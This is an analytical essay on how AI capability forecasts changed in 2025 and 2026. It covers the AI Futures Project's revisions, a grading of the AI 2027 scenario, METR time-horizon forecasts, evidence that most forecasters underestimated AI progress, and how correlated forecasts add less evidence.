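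The November revision was the largest, and METR's assessment of Anthropic was its main cause. The forecasters inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up from that assessment, and even the most aggressive of the project's August models had put the chance of that at under 4%. Such a large miss within three months is some reason to doubt the model's forecasts for the years ahead, although the 1.7 estimate is uncertain and events with a 4% chance do happen.

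Lifland's own forecasts missed by about as much. In December 2025 he gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by mid-2027. He and his colleagues now think it more likely than not that a SAR, a more advanced milestone, will arrive by the end of 2027.

Newspapers often overstated how much forecasts changed in 2025. The Guardian, for example, reported that a leading expert had delayed the timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. Such articles compared 2027, which had been the forecasters' most likely single year, with medians from the new model. The median can be much later than the most likely year because AI could arrive decades after that year but not decades before it. Lifland's December 2025 forecast for the Automated Coder had a median of mid-2032 but a 90th percentile of 2085. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain in a note added to *AI 2027* in November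 2025 that their medians were already later than 2027 when they published the scenario.

The delays of 2025 were also small compared with the revisions that came before. Lifland's median for AGI, by which he means roughly TED-AI, was 2060 in 2021. He then moved it earlier five times, to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. Kokotajlo's median went from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022. Five revisions in the same direction suggest that a forecaster is reacting too slowly, since someone who expects to move a date earlier should do so at once.

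### Grading AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario contains many numerical predictions, so readers can compare it with events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) calculates how fast each measure changed relative to the scenario. For example, if the scenario predicted a change six months after publication and it took a year, the pace was 50%.

Overall, they put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, rose by 2.5 points by mid-2025 instead of the predicted 13. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation about four months later than predicted, but its revenue was slightly ahead, at $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 104% of the pace implied by the project's model, but at 66% of the pace on the scenario's published chart, which contained an error.

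The project raised its overall figure to about 75% in July 2026, and to between 70% and 90% in August. The choice of averaging method changes the figure about as much as these revisions did, so the rise may not reflect an acceleration. When Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the original results over individual predictions instead of categories, they got a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

In the scenario, AI automates coding at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and reaches superintelligence about a year later. Dividing these intervals by the pace gives new dates:

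| Pace relative to AI 2027 | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | Spring 2028 |

This assumes the pace relative to the scenario stays the same. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in compute and staff to slow. With that adjustment, the 65% pace would lead to automated coding in mid-2028 and superintelligence in mid-2030.

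*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check, was more favorable. It found that everything the scenario had timed for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September, so progress was about one month behind. But the scenario was only six months old by then, so five months of predicted progress had taken six. At that pace, 83% of the predicted rate, a milestone forecast for 33 months away would arrive almost seven months late.

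A grade of 65% or 75% is about what the scenario's own contributors should have expected. Astral Codex Ten had described the scenario as about the 80th percentile for speed, meaning there was an 80% chance that progress would be slower.

How well AI 2027 has fared depends on which measures get the most weight. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mainly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. By the project's own estimate, AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. An AI 2027 author correctly replied that revenue, another measure of real usefulness, had since overtaken the prediction. AI 2027 predicted that the largest company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

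Revenue is only a partial answer to the objection, because the scenario depends far more on faster research than on sales. The project's view has also changed most on the research speed-up. That measure was the furthest behind schedule in February, but in November Lifland and colleagues placed it five months ahead. Some of that change is real progress, but some probably comes from how poorly anyone could measure the speed-up at either date, so any grade for it is provisional.

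### Two forecasts of the time horizon

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. Seven weeks later, after METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative. With ten months of progress still to come, she no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. Her new guess for the year-end horizon was over 100 hours.

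In November METR measured time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. By that figure, her January forecast was very good and her correction was a mistake. Reaching 100 hours would take another 1.9 doublings, or nearly seven months at the current pace, so models would not get there by the end of December.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to her, because METR had replaced its tasks with harder ones, and the newest models might have scored above 100 hours on the old ones. Still, she had changed her forecast by a factor of four in response to one new model, whose time horizon could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. She had other reasons too, such as agents that had built a web browser and a C compiler from precise instructions, but agents do far better on such easily checked software than on METR's tasks.

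Greenblatt had revised his forecast in the other direction in August 2025, when he concluded from GPT-5 that the very fast progress he had thought possible wasn't happening. He lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. He expected time horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years.

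METR's latest doubling time is about 110 days, so he seems to have expected much slower growth than occurred. But the horizons were close to his forecast. If the leading horizon had started at GPT-5's original estimate of 2.3 hours and doubled every 170 days, it would have reached about 15 hours by 20 November 2026. Starting from METR's revised estimate for GPT-5, 3.6 hours, it would have reached 24 hours. The measured 27 hours is less than one doubling above either figure. A forecaster could therefore look right or wrong depending on whether the comparison uses the horizon's length or its growth rate, and the change of tasks makes both comparisons rough.

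Greenblatt's lower estimate in August was a reasonable response to one disappointing release, but he reversed it within a year. By the spring of 2026 he put the probability of full automation by the same date at slightly under 30%, higher than before GPT-5.

### Who underestimated progress

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts by several groups with about 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on questions such as wars and elections, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

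Some of the forecasts come from LEAP, a panel in which the Forecasting Research Institute asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and also scored his own answers.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
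| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd traces his early mistakes to two causes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as small, although it can reflect as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

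Because he scored the end-of-December forecasts in October, he could already identify some that were too low, but not any that were too high. One of his own estimates, $225 billion of revenue for the leading AI companies, may still prove too optimistic. But the forecasts for mathematics and programming missed by so much that two more months could hardly change the verdict on them.

AI progressed in mathematics faster than nearly everyone expected. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. AI solved its first Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 and a second, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027. Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament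 had given a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

Enthusiasts did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, mostly early in their careers and worried about AI, forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
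| RE-Bench (1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

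The benchmark forecasts were very close, but the other two were not, even though revenue had been easy to look up. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure, but forecasters who expected the usual two- or threefold growth would still have been too low, because revenue grew almost fivefold.

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Greenblatt explained his doubts in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis arguably meets that standard in mathematics, but nothing comparable has happened in most other disciplines. If Todd's rule for six-month predictions held over longer periods, the forecast could come true as late as mid-2030.

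### The range of views in late 2026

Several prominent forecasters gave new probabilities in the weeks after METR's assessment. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, said in an interview (Patel, 2026) that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. By superintelligence he meant AI much better than people at almost everything.

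Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, was a little more cautious than the AI Futures Project. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a SAR in 2027 at slightly under 50%. He said he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028. He worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the normal expectation, and thought many of them were only making revisions they should have made months earlier.

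The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has changed his mind more visibly. In June 2025 he argued that language models were hard to use for ordinary work because they don't keep learning on the job as people do (Patel, 2025). In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still thinks this weakness limits today's models, but he expects superintelligence by 2030. Some insiders had reached a similar view earlier. Anthropic's Jack Clark wrote in May, in *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026), that he had reluctantly come to believe that AI research would soon be automated from end to end.

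Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself on a fixed stock of chips within three years, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Both accept that AI is improving quickly, so they disagree almost entirely about premise 7.

| Who | When | Milestone | Forecast |
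|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Slightly above 50% in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence, without a slowdown | About 33% within a year |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Expected by 2030 |
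| Erdil | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Metaculus and Manifold forecasts, combined | December 2025 | AGI | 50% by 2030 |
| Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | AI better and cheaper than people at every task | Median of 2047 |
| Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | Full automation of every occupation | Median of 2116 |

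The last two rows come from the same respondents and describe almost the same situation, but their dates are 69 years apart. Answers also changed depending on whether respondents estimated the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year by which it would reach a given probability. Most respondents had probably not thought about the question for long. They also answered before any of AI's achievements in 2025 and 2026, and a similar group was wrong about mathematics by 28 years. The combined Metaculus and Manifold figure is newer, but it draws on several questions that don't share a single definition of AGI.

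Two sceptics, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, object to how the question is framed. They argue that AI will change society as electricity did, over decades, because people and organisations take a long time to adopt new technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warned readers not to adopt this view just because GPT-5 had disappointed them. By the same logic, better models alone don't refute it. Todd also notes that large effects on employment and GDP have not appeared, as he and most other forecasters expected. But the thesis is more convincing about how fast the economy will change than about what AI will be able to do inside the company that builds it, where adoption can take days.

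The philosopher Dan Williams takes a middle position in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). He argues that responsible sceptics should accept how fast AI is improving and doubt only the speed and scale of what comes next. One reason he gives for doubt is that predictions of sudden, unprecedented change have nearly always been wrong, so such a claim should start with a low probability. He adds that no sceptical argument he knows of is decisive.

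A low starting probability is reasonable, but it matters less once there is strong evidence. Someone who starts at 2% and then sees evidence ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false should move to 17%, close to Erdil's estimate. Reaching Kokotajlo's estimate would take evidence about fifty times as likely if the claim is true, and METR's single, heavily redacted assessment of one company is probably not that strong.

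### What a good record on benchmarks is worth

People who expected fast progress have mostly been right about benchmarks, but that is not a good reason to trust their dates for superintelligence. In Epoch AI's review, respondents who expected AI to surpass people at every task by 2030 forecast the 2025 results about as well as those who expected it later. The group with later dates did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance.

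Two forecasters can agree about next year's scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Lifland and Erdil have disagreed in this way for some time. When both sides predict the same scores, the scores can't be evidence for one side over the other.

Forecasters' records are still some evidence of how far to trust them. Anyone who confidently predicted that language models would stall has been wrong on the kind of question they claimed to understand, and that should count against their later dates for superintelligence. Kokotajlo deserves some credit for the scenario he wrote in 2021, mostly from intuition, of AI's development up to 2026. Williams notes that it has held up surprisingly well. But it covered five years of improving models and didn't test whether automated researchers would speed up their own progress, because none existed.

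Forecasts of superintelligence itself have no such record, since the predicted dates have either passed or not yet come. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, based on the computing power of the brain. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used similar reasoning to predict the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project thinks these forecasts have held up well compared with others from the time. That may be so, but Moravec's first date was wrong, and Kurzweil's and Legg's forecasts look good mainly because many forecasters now predict similar dates.

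The coming year should test the two sides' forecasts better than benchmarks have. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects robots that fold laundry at about human speed and AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop. If automated researchers are running Anthropic by December 2027, Erdil's forecast will look much too slow. If they aren't, that will be weaker evidence against Kokotajlo, because he gives nearly even odds that full automation won't arrive that year.

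### Agreement among forecasters

Many well-informed people moved their forecasts earlier within about two weeks in November. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had reached the same conclusion separately, because most were reacting to METR's assessment and several were also reacting to one another. The mathematician Olle Häggström was already shortening his forecast when Christiano's interview came out, and *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) describes the interview as a further reason to do so.

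Other people's views also influenced the older revisions. Kokotajlo moved his forecast to 2028 in February 2025 because an argument by Lifland and a colleague convinced him, and in August he moved it to a later date after talking to Greenblatt. Lifland thinks he shortened his own forecast in 2024 partly because he was spending time around people who expected AI sooner. In 2021 he had lengthened it, reasoning that people who choose to work on AI safety are likely to be those who expect powerful AI soon.

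It is sensible for forecasters to learn from well-informed colleagues, but their agreement then adds less evidence. Suppose ten forecasters make errors of similar size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.8. The average of their forecasts has 82% of the error variance of a single forecast, about the same as averaging 1.2 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, averaging all ten is still less accurate than averaging two independent forecasts.

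Nobody knows how correlated these forecasts are, but the forecasters clearly don't just copy each other. Erdil read the same evidence as Kokotajlo, and his forecast stayed far below Kokotajlo's. Mowshowitz had taken the companies' statements seriously before METR confirmed part of them. But those statements and METR's assessment both depend heavily on what happened inside Anthropic. A comparable measurement at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, by people who had not worked on the first one, would add more information than another ten forecasts based on the same report.
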